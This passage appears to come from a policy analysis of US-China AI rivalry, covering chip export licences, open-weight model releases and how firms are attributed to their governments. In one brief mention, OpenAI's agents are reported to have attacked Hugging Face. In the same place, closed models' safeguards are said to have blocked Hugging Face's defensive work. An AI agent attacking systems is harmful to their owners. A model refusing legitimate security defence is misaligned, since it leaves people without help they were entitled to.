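| Chips that companies asked to ship to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Chips that the Commerce Department approved in those months | 879,000 |
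| Delivered to China by May 2026 | None |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The first two figures are from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and include AMD's equivalent chip. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) repeats Reuters' finding that no chips had been delivered by May. On 14 July Kessler told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

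Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese officials had offered companies limited numbers of the chips for training models but wanted them to run the models on Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when Beijing first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, most of the chips the United States had allowed each company still had to stay outside the mainland.

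The estimate of 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $10,000 each, far below the market price, that many chips would be worth $6 billion. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and hardly any had shipped before July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high.

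### One week in November

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after what Nvidia described as personal behaviour inconsistent with its code of conduct. News reports had alleged an affair with the head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing denies that the company's head is a spy.

Three days later BIS announced a rule on remote access, in which a customer rents computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the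 user is a qualifying American company. Officials said the rule was meant to close a way around the existing controls.

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The same day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. Her statement that shipments had stopped was new. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast, but in August it had already assumed no Chinese revenue from data-centre computing and then sold $2.4 billion of these chips.

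On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and the remote-access rule took effect. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chose the same day to publish the licence figures. Mast was using his own legal authority to embarrass an administration of his own party, and the rule took effect when the government's official journal printed it. But a Chinese official who assumed these events were part of a single American plan would have seen a deliberate humiliation.

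By early December, the January rule still allowed H200 licences, but Nvidia was not using them and Beijing had not approved large imports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that meets the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Chinese demand for American chips had therefore continued despite Beijing's discouragement.

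### Three explanations for the reversals

Lutnick's remark is the best evidence that Washington wanted to keep China dependent. Under that strategy, the United States would sell chips good enough to take customers from Huawei but too weak to let China catch up. Kessler's defence of the H200 and the refusal to sell the better Blackwell chips both fit this strategy. The April 2025 ban does not, because it sent Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Nor does the November 2026 rule, since renting American computing power abroad is a form of dependence. It would also have been foolish for a government pursuing dependence to announce it on television. Lutnick may have been offering a strategic excuse for a commercial decision to satisfy critics at home.

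Disagreement inside the government explains the changes of direction better. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff). Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. The firm also notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power, so BIS may have been distancing itself from the legal risk as well as the policy.

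The licences show a similar split. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent while the company was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Critics objected to this and to the approval of 75,000 chips for Alibaba, but the Pentagon added Alibaba to the list only in June 2026, after the period the committee's figures cover. Commerce replied that its rule includes significant national security requirements.

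Successful lobbying explains the timing of the concessions. Huang met Trump just before the H20 reversal and campaigned for months before the H200 decision. On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, answered questions from members of Congress behind closed doors. According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Commerce showed Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales early in 2026. Nvidia then collected comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to American agencies on a call, at Kessler's request.

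Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and nobody has shown that Commerce accepted the Chinese edits. The summary also comes from a committee that opposes the sales. Still, the testimony makes it hard to present the conditions as purely a security judgment.

Lobbying had clear limits. Huang reportedly dined with Trump in Florida days before the H20 ban, and he never got permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. The tighter rule came three days after he resigned. His friendship with the president might have held it back until then, but the scandal had also increased pressure from Congress, and the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

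Bessent's description of the ban as a negotiating chip suggests a fourth possibility, that Trump allowed chip sales in exchange for concessions on rare earths. This may be the best explanation of the July 2025 reversal, since Lutnick also mentioned magnets. It works less well for November 2026, when a new restriction took effect on the day the two presidents met.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Officials who feared Chinese AI and officials who wanted sales competed to influence the president's decision. Huang strengthened the second group, and trade talks affected when each group won. The second group argued that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, and some of its members probably believed it.

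### What a Chinese analyst could have told from outside

In July 2025 an analyst in Beijing could not have told whether Washington was licensing the chips to keep China dependent on them, because the government was divided, or because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was persuasive. The refusals were more useful evidence, since the April ban counted against the dependence explanation and Washington's refusal to license Blackwell chips counted against the idea that Huang got whatever he asked for. By November 2026 the BIS press release had made the division inside the government public.

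Some Chinese companies had better evidence. If Teter's account is right, Alibaba and ByteDance knew early in 2026 that an American company was taking their comments to the officials writing the conditions. The US Congress learned this in December. If the companies told their own government, which is unknown, Beijing had a strong reason to favour the lobbying explanation months before any American outsider could.

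Beijing's response probably depended little on which explanation it accepted. If Washington wanted China to rely on Nvidia's chips, China had to avoid doing so. If policy depended on which officials were winning, or on Huang's access to the president, supply could stop whenever either changed. In every case it made sense to buy a few chips for training, where Chinese products were weakest, and leave the rest of the market to domestic companies. Nvidia's halt showed that this caution was reasonable, although Beijing's own import limits may have helped cause the halt.

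Beijing's limits on the H200 also weaken Huang's argument, which assumed that China would stay with American technology if Washington allowed it. His defenders can reply that the offer came too late, after the April ban had shown Chinese officials how easily Washington could cut off supply. Nobody can test what would have happened if H20 sales had continued uninterrupted.

### Why a profitable concession reassures so little

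Letting a rival buy restricted chips could reassure it if doing so carried the kind of risk that Kydd's model requires. Allowing H20 sales carried little risk, as Lutnick and Trump made clear by publicly calling the chip fourth-best and obsolete. The sales were also expected to bring the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, so even a government that wanted to hold China back would have been glad to allow them.

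An illustrative calculation shows the effect. An observer in Beijing begins undecided, with a belief of 0.50 that Washington wants a stable relationship. A government that wants stability would approve a profitable sale with probability 0.8, and one that wants China behind and paying would approve it with probability 0.7. After the approval the belief is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53.

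Suppose instead that Washington guaranteed supply of a strong chip for several years and took no payment. The first kind of government might do this with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. The belief that Washington is the first kind would then rise to 0.80, because few governments with hostile aims would give up so much.

The H200 was a better signal than the H20. Chinese products still could not match all its capabilities, and Trump accepted fierce criticism from both parties for approving its sale. A Chinese observer could reasonably have seen that as a political sacrifice. But Trump and Kessler defended the sale by explaining how it benefited American taxpayers and companies, and Chinese officials could hear that defense too. The more it persuaded Americans, the less reason Beijing had to see the sale as a sacrifice. The approval also did not bind Washington, which could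 change the terms at any time.

Both Nvidia and the US government expected to gain from the sale, so goodwill is not needed to explain it. The size of the payment hardly affects this. Twenty-five per cent of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a trivial sum for the US Treasury, and the tariff may have raised less.

Beijing's refusal is more informative because it hurt China's own AI companies. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power and paying triple prices while, if the reports are right, hundreds of thousands of usable chips sat in Hong Kong. A government that cared mainly about catching up quickly in AI would have let the chips in. Protecting domestic chipmakers has its own benefits, but the harm to AI companies suggests that officials put independence from American suppliers ahead of the fastest possible progress. Officials did not announce the limits or explain them to Washington,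 so in Jervis's terms the limits are closer to an index than to a signal.

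## The American turn to open-weight models

Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI models, so it gains when many organisations run open-weight models themselves instead of buying answers from OpenAI or Anthropic. In early 2025 Chinese companies published many of the best open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed. By late 2026 OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta had all released new open-weight models, and the White House described its support for them as long-standing policy. The American companies made several of the main decisions before the government had announced a position, though a Chinese official might see a national campaign.

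### Which decisions came before the policy

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. He said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and changing it was not the top priority. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 March it promised to do so within months.

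| Date in 2025 | Companies | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Altman says OpenAI needs a different open-source strategy | |
| March | Google publishes Gemma 3; Nvidia publishes reasoning models built on Meta's Llama; OpenAI promises an open-weight model | Officials collect comments for an AI Action Plan |
| 23 July | | The White House publishes the plan, which endorses open models |
| 30 July | Mark Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it publishes | |
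| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss | |
| 14 August | Nvidia commits $77 million to open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory | The National Science Foundation commits $75 million to the same project |

The plan's full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". The administration wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values" but left the choice of whether to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer". Its recommended actions were modest and did not include paying companies to publish frontier models. The plan called for easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, a new research strategy, and meetings to help small businesses adopt open models.

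Even this much support surprised observers. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. If officials had been directing companies towards openness since January, we would not expect them to still disagree about it in July.

OpenAI released gpt-oss as two models under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. The larger came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, on standard reasoning tests. Altman had postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety testing, so he probably did not time it to coincide with the plan. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept it closed.

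Altman presented gpt-oss as part of an AI industry built in the United States on democratic values, which sounds like the administration's language. But he had been writing about "democratic" AI since at least 2024, and OpenAI had sent its own proposals for the plan in March. The similar wording could mean that OpenAI influenced officials or that it followed them.

Zuckerberg's statement is good evidence against a coordinated campaign. Meta had published more strong models than any other large American company, and a week after the White House endorsed openness, he was preparing to publish less. His reason was probably commercial, since developers had received Llama 4 poorly that spring.

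The overlap in dates was partly due to DeepSeek, which gave OpenAI a reason to worry about losing developers and officials a reason to worry about foreign models becoming the standard. When the plan appeared, Interconnects, a newsletter by the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert, noted that start-ups were mostly building on Alibaba's Qwen models, while larger companies hesitated to use Chinese ones. The government and OpenAI could have responded to the same problem in the same way without either instructing the other.

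The $75 million grant to the Allen Institute was different because the government paid for the models. It came ten months before China's national AI fund bought into DeepSeek. An observer who counts that stake as state-enabling has to count the American grant too, although the grant was far less than a frontier model costs.

### Washington's support in 2026

A year after the plan, more than 200 companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to invest in shared data and computing power. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

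Anthropic declined to sign, and Amodei argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from public information. Such a wide disagreement among the leading laboratories is hard to reconcile with a single national plan. It also matches the firms' commercial interests fairly closely. Anthropic earns its revenue from closed models. OpenAI does too, but it had little to lose by signing as long as its best models stayed closed.

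In early August the White House told companies that its voluntary pre-release testing would exclude open-weight models. According to Xinhua, the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, although officials might later review an open model if its abilities jumped. Yao attributed the difference partly to practicality, but Meta also controls its weights until it publishes them, so officials could test a Meta model as easily as one from OpenAI. Testing an open model before release arguably matters more, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards the way the government withdrew Fable 5 in June.

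The exemption saves a company little time, since the tests are voluntary, but it assures developers that the administration does not plan to block them. A preference for open models therefore explains it better than convenience does, which fits Yao's other point about American fears of Chinese models.

Six days later, on 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a good personal computer. Meta must have trained it well before the exemption. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* describes the accompanying 14-page essay, in which Zuckerberg rejected the idea that the only safe path is an "extreme concentration of power". He told the US government that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that blocking foreign open models would not solve the problem.

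Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which Meta had used to make Glimmer from a larger model of its own. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". His position was much closer to what China's commerce ministry argued a month later than to the White House memorandum of April. Anyone in Beijing who took his view for American policy would have expected Washington to drop its complaints about Chinese laboratories.

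In October Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the best American open model by a wide margin and thought it had helped halve the gap with China. It still trailed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which were already months old. A few days earlier Meta had unveiled a better model, Muse Wonder, but kept its weights private. Lambert's newsletter had signed the companies' letter in July, so he is not a neutral judge of openness, though he sharply criticised Meta's licence.

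The administration's actions on open-weight AI fell short of its statements. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that includes crypto but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission is weak evidence, but a government running a national campaign for open-weight models would probably have included them. In November the House members who chair the homeland security and China committees were still asking for more computing power for American open-model developers.

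The strongest sign of official backing came on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang eleven days after he had resigned. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Trump and Vice President Vance had personally intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on the connection. If the account is accurate, the president helped Huang regain his job partly because of a policy that also helps sell Nvidia's chips. That moves American open models towards being state-enabled, but the company seems to have influenced the government at least as much as the government influenced the company.

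### How China's companies and government came to openness

The sequence was similar in China, where DeepSeek published its models for its own reasons and official praise followed. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Alibaba published Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service and that MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. He calls Chinese openness an outcome of competition, not a directed strategy, but warns that the state can still direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

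Not all Chinese companies choose open source. ByteDance's main chatbot, Doubao, is closed. But in a September 2025 essay, Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing who has frequent contact with officials, wrote that Chinese companies uniformly choose open source, and compared the result to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". He argued that developers in many countries would build on Chinese models and American companies would lose the monopoly they hoped for.

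Di wanted Beijing to push this much further. The English translation of his *China's AI Strategy* calls on China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to win over third countries quickly, "even at a loss if necessary". Di described the effect of what companies were already doing and then recommended a policy, which he would hardly have needed to do if the policy already existed. The passage is therefore not proof of a state plan, though an American reader could easily quote it as such. It is evidence that people near the government saw strategic value in open models by late 2025.

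In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation based in the city. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Xi's support as unconditional. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He notes that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster's reading better fits what officials did that autumn.

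Chinese models have spread abroad. The Japanese government helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, which turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Neither choice required Chinese officials to persuade a foreign government, because the weights were free to download.

Kendra Schaefer argues that openness has become a geopolitical position for China. The summary of her Trivium China Podcast episode says that roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese models, but it gives no method for the count. The figure is plausible for recent uploads, since Stanford researchers reported 63% for new derivatives in September 2025, but it would be more surprising as a share of all derivatives ever posted. Either way, it counts modified copies regardless of how many people use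 them. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality, which suggests that many people choose Chinese models because they are better and would switch to comparable Western ones.

### Signs that Beijing may restrict releases

In early July 2026, days before Xi's speech, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for this account, but on 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

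The draft would restrict the core technology of models that meet any one of several tests. In Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), a Beijing law firm lists them:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- performance among the world's leaders on set measures;
- training on data that the state classes as important, with some exceptions.

Tools for attacking critical infrastructure would be banned outright. The first threshold is the one in the export controls on model weights that the Biden administration proposed in January 2025. The proposed rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

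Chinese officials said they were not ending openness. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Exporters would still have to register to get an automatic licence. Registration is already required while officials revise the draft, including for companies that license model weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this interim requirement unprecedented and suggests that Beijing wants data before it decides what to license. It remains unclear how far the requirement applies to weights that a company posts online.

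Webster argued in August that Beijing had in effect already accepted the release of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, because it could have stopped them and chose not to. But officials may not have looked closely at every release. The duty to register would remove that doubt if it covers open releases.

In November Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, lists the decision among companies' responses to the proposed ban. Tencent and Moonshot had also reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems. Alibaba had a commercial motive as well. Graylin had found that the company was already debating whether to keep giving models away or protect its revenue. If Alibaba publishes the weights after the rules are final, the rules probably caused the delay. If it keeps the flagship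 closed while rivals publish models of the same size, the commercial motive is the better explanation.

Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases. Webster also thinks cyber threats are a more likely trigger than fear of dissidents, who would need expensive hardware and would still communicate on monitored platforms. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Beijing's ban on exporting attack tools was already in the draft by then or followed within weeks, so it is not yet clear whether such attacks would lead Beijing to go further.

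### Why an open release is hard to interpret

Publishing weights resembles the risky gesture in Kydd's model of reassurance, because rivals can use the weights as freely as friends can. American companies, for example, run Chinese open models every day. But publishing also brings the company users, attention and recruits, so a government with hostile aims would willingly allow it. An observer therefore has to work out why the company published the weights.

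A firm may release an open-weight model out of generosity, and engineers like Liang Wenfeng do take pride in sharing their work. It may also want market share, since free models attract developers who may later pay for services. A shortage of chips is another possible reason. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups without enough chips struggle to serve users while also training their next models, and a company in that position loses little by letting others run its models.

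A company that does not care about misuse would also publish its weights. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). But a careful developer may also think publishing is safer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used a Chinese open model instead, its chief executive told the UN Security Council (Roytburg).

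The release alone cannot distinguish these motives, but the company's later conduct can.

| Motive | Later acts that would point to it | Later acts that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Publishing the best model and the training methods even after many customers would pay for them | Charging successful users or restricting what they build |
| Market share | Closing the best model once developers depend on earlier ones | Continuing to publish the best model after winning most of the market |
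| Weakness in selling services | Closing new models soon after obtaining more chips or money | Publishing when the company could serve every customer itself |
| Disregard for misuse | Publishing without safety tests and changing nothing after an attack | Delaying a release or removing dangerous abilities when no law requires it |

Meta's conduct suggests that it mainly wants market share. It kept Muse Wonder closed, and its licence for Muse Spark Open requires any company that uses the model and earns more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. OpenAI seems to have done something similar by releasing gpt-oss while keeping GPT-5 closed. Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, which is evidence that it did not disregard misuse.

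DeepSeek's motives are easier to test. It published its models when it was short of chips and money, so its openness could have come from conviction or necessity. Its October funding round weakens the case for necessity. If DeepSeek now has the resources to sell its best model widely and still publishes it, Liang's account of his motives becomes more credible.

Safety measures by Chinese companies have become harder to interpret since October. When Tencent removes cyber abilities from a model, it may be acting from caution or complying early with a proposed ban. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 in August is somewhat better evidence of the company's own caution, because it came before the proposal. However, Z.ai had already attended the July meetings with officials.

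To learn what the governments intend, an observer needs acts that require them to give something up. If Beijing paid for foreign countries to use Chinese models at a loss, as Di proposed, that would show openness had become state policy, which Xi's praise does not. In the United States, the administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and the two House chairs want to bar those models from federal agencies and contractors. Such measures would show that Washington prefers American open models, which is a different aim from openness itself. The exemption from testing has required little sacrifice from the administration so far, but it would be much harder to maintain after a serious attack with an American open-weight model.

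## Why Chinese and American firms are attributed to their governments differently

American officials have attributed Chinese companies' conduct to Beijing more readily, and in more authoritative documents, than Chinese officials have attributed American companies' conduct to Washington.

| Company conduct | Who treated it as the government's | What the public evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's releases | A House committee and a State Department official | Little state involvement in R1, more by late 2026 |
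| American companies' papers on China | Chinese state media and a state-linked account, though some state media blamed profit | Agreement with Washington on chips, open disagreement on slowing down |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Almost nobody | Separation on the subjects in dispute |
| Distillation by Chinese laboratories | Three American security agencies, which thought Beijing probably knew | Official encouragement of distillation, but no known order to use fake accounts |
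| Stargate | President Macron, who announced a French equivalent | Private money, with official help on permits |
| Nvidia's chip sales | China's internet regulator, which suspected backdoors | Official control over sales, but no published evidence of backdoors |
| Open-weight releases | American commentators, about Chinese models | Official praise in both countries after companies had begun |

Each case involved a doubtful reading or an open disagreement between a government and its companies, so the cases cannot show how often observers get attribution right. They do show who accuses firms of acting for their government. In Washington, the accusers were a congressional committee, a senior diplomat and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose conclusions can lead to bans and sanctions. In Beijing, they were mostly newspapers and a social media account. When China's commerce ministry linked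 the US government to American companies in September, it accused Washington of serving the companies, whereas the American charge is that Chinese companies serve Beijing.

### What ties Chinese companies to the state

Chinese law provides the best-known argument for treating the two countries' companies differently. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist in and cooperate in national intelligence work" and to keep that work secret. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) places the law in a series of security laws that began in 2014. The counter-terrorism law of 2015, for example, requires telecoms and internet companies to help investigators with decryption. The secrecy rule matters as much as the duty to help, because it stops a company that has complied from admitting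 it, which leaves a company that has never received a request unable to prove that.

The Communist Party also has members and cells inside companies. Its rules have long called for a cell in any organisation with more than three Party members, but officials enforced this lightly in private firms until Xi Jinping made it a priority. By 2018, 1.88 million non-state companies, 73 per cent of the total, had a cell. Some owners worried that the cells would interfere in management. A cell doesn't necessarily run the company, and at Huawei management seems to have largely co-opted the Party branch. But as CNAS (2019) argued, unspoken rules and internal Party committees make it hard for outsiders to tell a private Chinese company from a state-owned one.

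Chinese state investment firms have also bought into listed private companies, typically taking less than 3 per cent of each. After share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, a group of state funds bought so widely that it held shares in half of all listed companies. Some small holdings carry special powers. In 2016 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, bought 1 per cent of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto its content.

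The state's investment in DeepSeek may serve a wider purpose than profit. Angela Zhang (2026), writing in The Wire China, describes "platform state capitalism", in which the government manages companies much as a technology platform manages its users. It attracts them with subsidies, regulates their dealings with one another and limits their ability to leave. She expected the national AI fund's investment to keep DeepSeek's products in line with China's strategy, above all in adapting its models to Chinese chips. But she wrote before the funding round closed, and the fund got about 0.3 per cent of the company, so this influence would have to come mainly from other sources, such as regulation.

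Punishment gives entrepreneurs a reason to be careful even when the state owns no part of their firms. In 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale days before its launch, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. The same year a court sentenced the property developer Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years in prison, officially for corruption, after he called Xi a clown. *Party-state capitalism in China* defines the country's system as one in which the Party's political survival comes before economic development.

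Ownership is a poor guide to how close a Chinese company is to the state, as Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They found that large private companies resembled state-owned ones in their subsidies, market access and role in carrying out government policy. At 95 of the 100 largest private companies, the founder or controller was a current or former member of a central or local state body, such as a people's congress.

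These ties matter even when nobody gives an order. A chief executive who remembers what happened to Ant Group will try to guess what officials want and do it first. The company's conduct then reflects the government's wishes, but an investigator would find no instruction. This is the best argument for giving Chinese companies a high attribution weight. It applies only where officials have made their wishes known, as they have on censorship and Chinese chips. Nothing public suggests that officials had a view in January 2025 on whether DeepSeek should publish R1.

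### Power to compel and responsibility for an act

In 2018 Senator John Cornyn, who was sponsoring a bill to tighten American reviews of foreign investment, said there was "no real difference" between state-owned and private Chinese companies in the national security risks an American company runs by partnering with them. The next year Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board made a broader claim. It said it would scrutinize private Chinese buyers more closely because there "is no such thing as a private company in China".

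Cornyn's claim is much easier to defend. Someone who shares data or technology with a Chinese company needs to know whether officials could demand it, and under the National Intelligence Law they probably could. That justifies caution like Homeland Security's over DeepSeek's servers, but it does not make officials responsible for what the company has already done, such as publishing its models. Article 7 requires help with intelligence work, and nobody has shown that officials used it to decide what a laboratory would build or release.

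It is also unclear how far the duty reaches in practice. Anthropic assumed that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos, the Party would have been the first to use it. In ChinAI, Ding grants that this assumption has some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to share what such a model found. But he cites research showing that the rules leave it unclear who must report and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. The same research casts doubt on whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports.

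American companies also receive secret demands. In 2008 Yahoo lost a case in a closed court over an order to help the government collect foreigners' communications, and the court papers became public only in 2014. Yahoo could at least contest the order in court, but an outsider who took its public silence as proof that it was not cooperating would have been wrong.

### Why the difference may be exaggerated

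Observers who treat Chinese laboratories as arms of the state usually assume the state wants what the laboratories are doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025), also in The Wire China, found little sign that Beijing was racing to build AGI. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent, top leaders had not made it a national target, and nobody had found investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In June 2026 Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but want it mainly for factories, hospitals and public services (Hass, Chan and Edelman, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, 2026).

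Published plans would be a poor guide to a secret programme, and a state could join a race it had not started. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat under President Obama, told the same Brookings podcast that Washington mostly used the race to justify policies after the fact, but that the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". Still, if Chan is right about Beijing's priorities, Liang Wenfeng's goal of building AGI is largely his own. A company whose main goal differs from its government's priorities shows some independence, even if it never publicly disagrees with officials.

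The number of Chinese AI companies also makes a single plan less likely. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025) reports a Chinese academic's account of hundreds of small and medium-sized firms competing to sell useful products. The academic said that AGI was not driving Party policy or the investment decisions of entrepreneurs and local governments. This is one person's account, given at an international meeting where a Chinese expert has reason to be reassuring. Kulacki adds that a very small group at the top of the Party controls Chinese AI, so competition among firms may last only as long as that group permits it.

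Many Americans also believe that China turns civilian technology into military power more easily than the United States does. They point to military-civil fusion, a policy under which private companies, universities and defence manufacturers are supposed to share research, production and logistics. In a paper forthcoming in Security Studies, Ding uses a four-channel measure to compare how efficiently the two countries use the same technologies, facilities and staff for military and industrial purposes, and concludes that China "lags significantly behind the U.S." His conclusion fits with the fact that China's state-owned defence companies still get more subsidies than private ones and are better integrated into the national innovation system. The American military reportedly used Claude in a war, while no published evidence confirms that the Chinese army has used a Chinese company's model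 in a similar way.

*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues for continued suspicion. It says Beijing stopped talking about the policy because it had strained relations with Washington, but kept pursuing it. The article and Ding can both be right, because Ding measures results and the article is about aims. A government that keeps trying to enlist private companies gives its rivals reason to distrust it, but if its efforts go badly, they have less reason to assume that any particular company is already taking part.

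The US government has also moved closer to its companies. In 2026 it punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term and took two of the company's models off the market in an evening. State shareholding is no longer peculiar to China, since the US government took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Angela Zhang cites reports that the Trump administration was discussing stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories, an idea that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed in some form. She warns that a government with a stake may hesitate to act against a laboratory over safety or competition. If a 0.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek is a sign of state control, then so is almost a tenth of Intel, yet few people treat an Intel product launch as American policy.

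These examples narrow the difference but do not remove it, because Anthropic could sue its government and no Chinese laboratory is known to have tried to sue Beijing. The difference is largest on subjects such as censorship, security requests and loyalty to the Party, where Beijing's wishes are clear and resistance would be dangerous. It is much smaller on prices, recruitment and launch timing, where Chinese companies mostly respond to each other.

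### American companies in Chinese and European eyes

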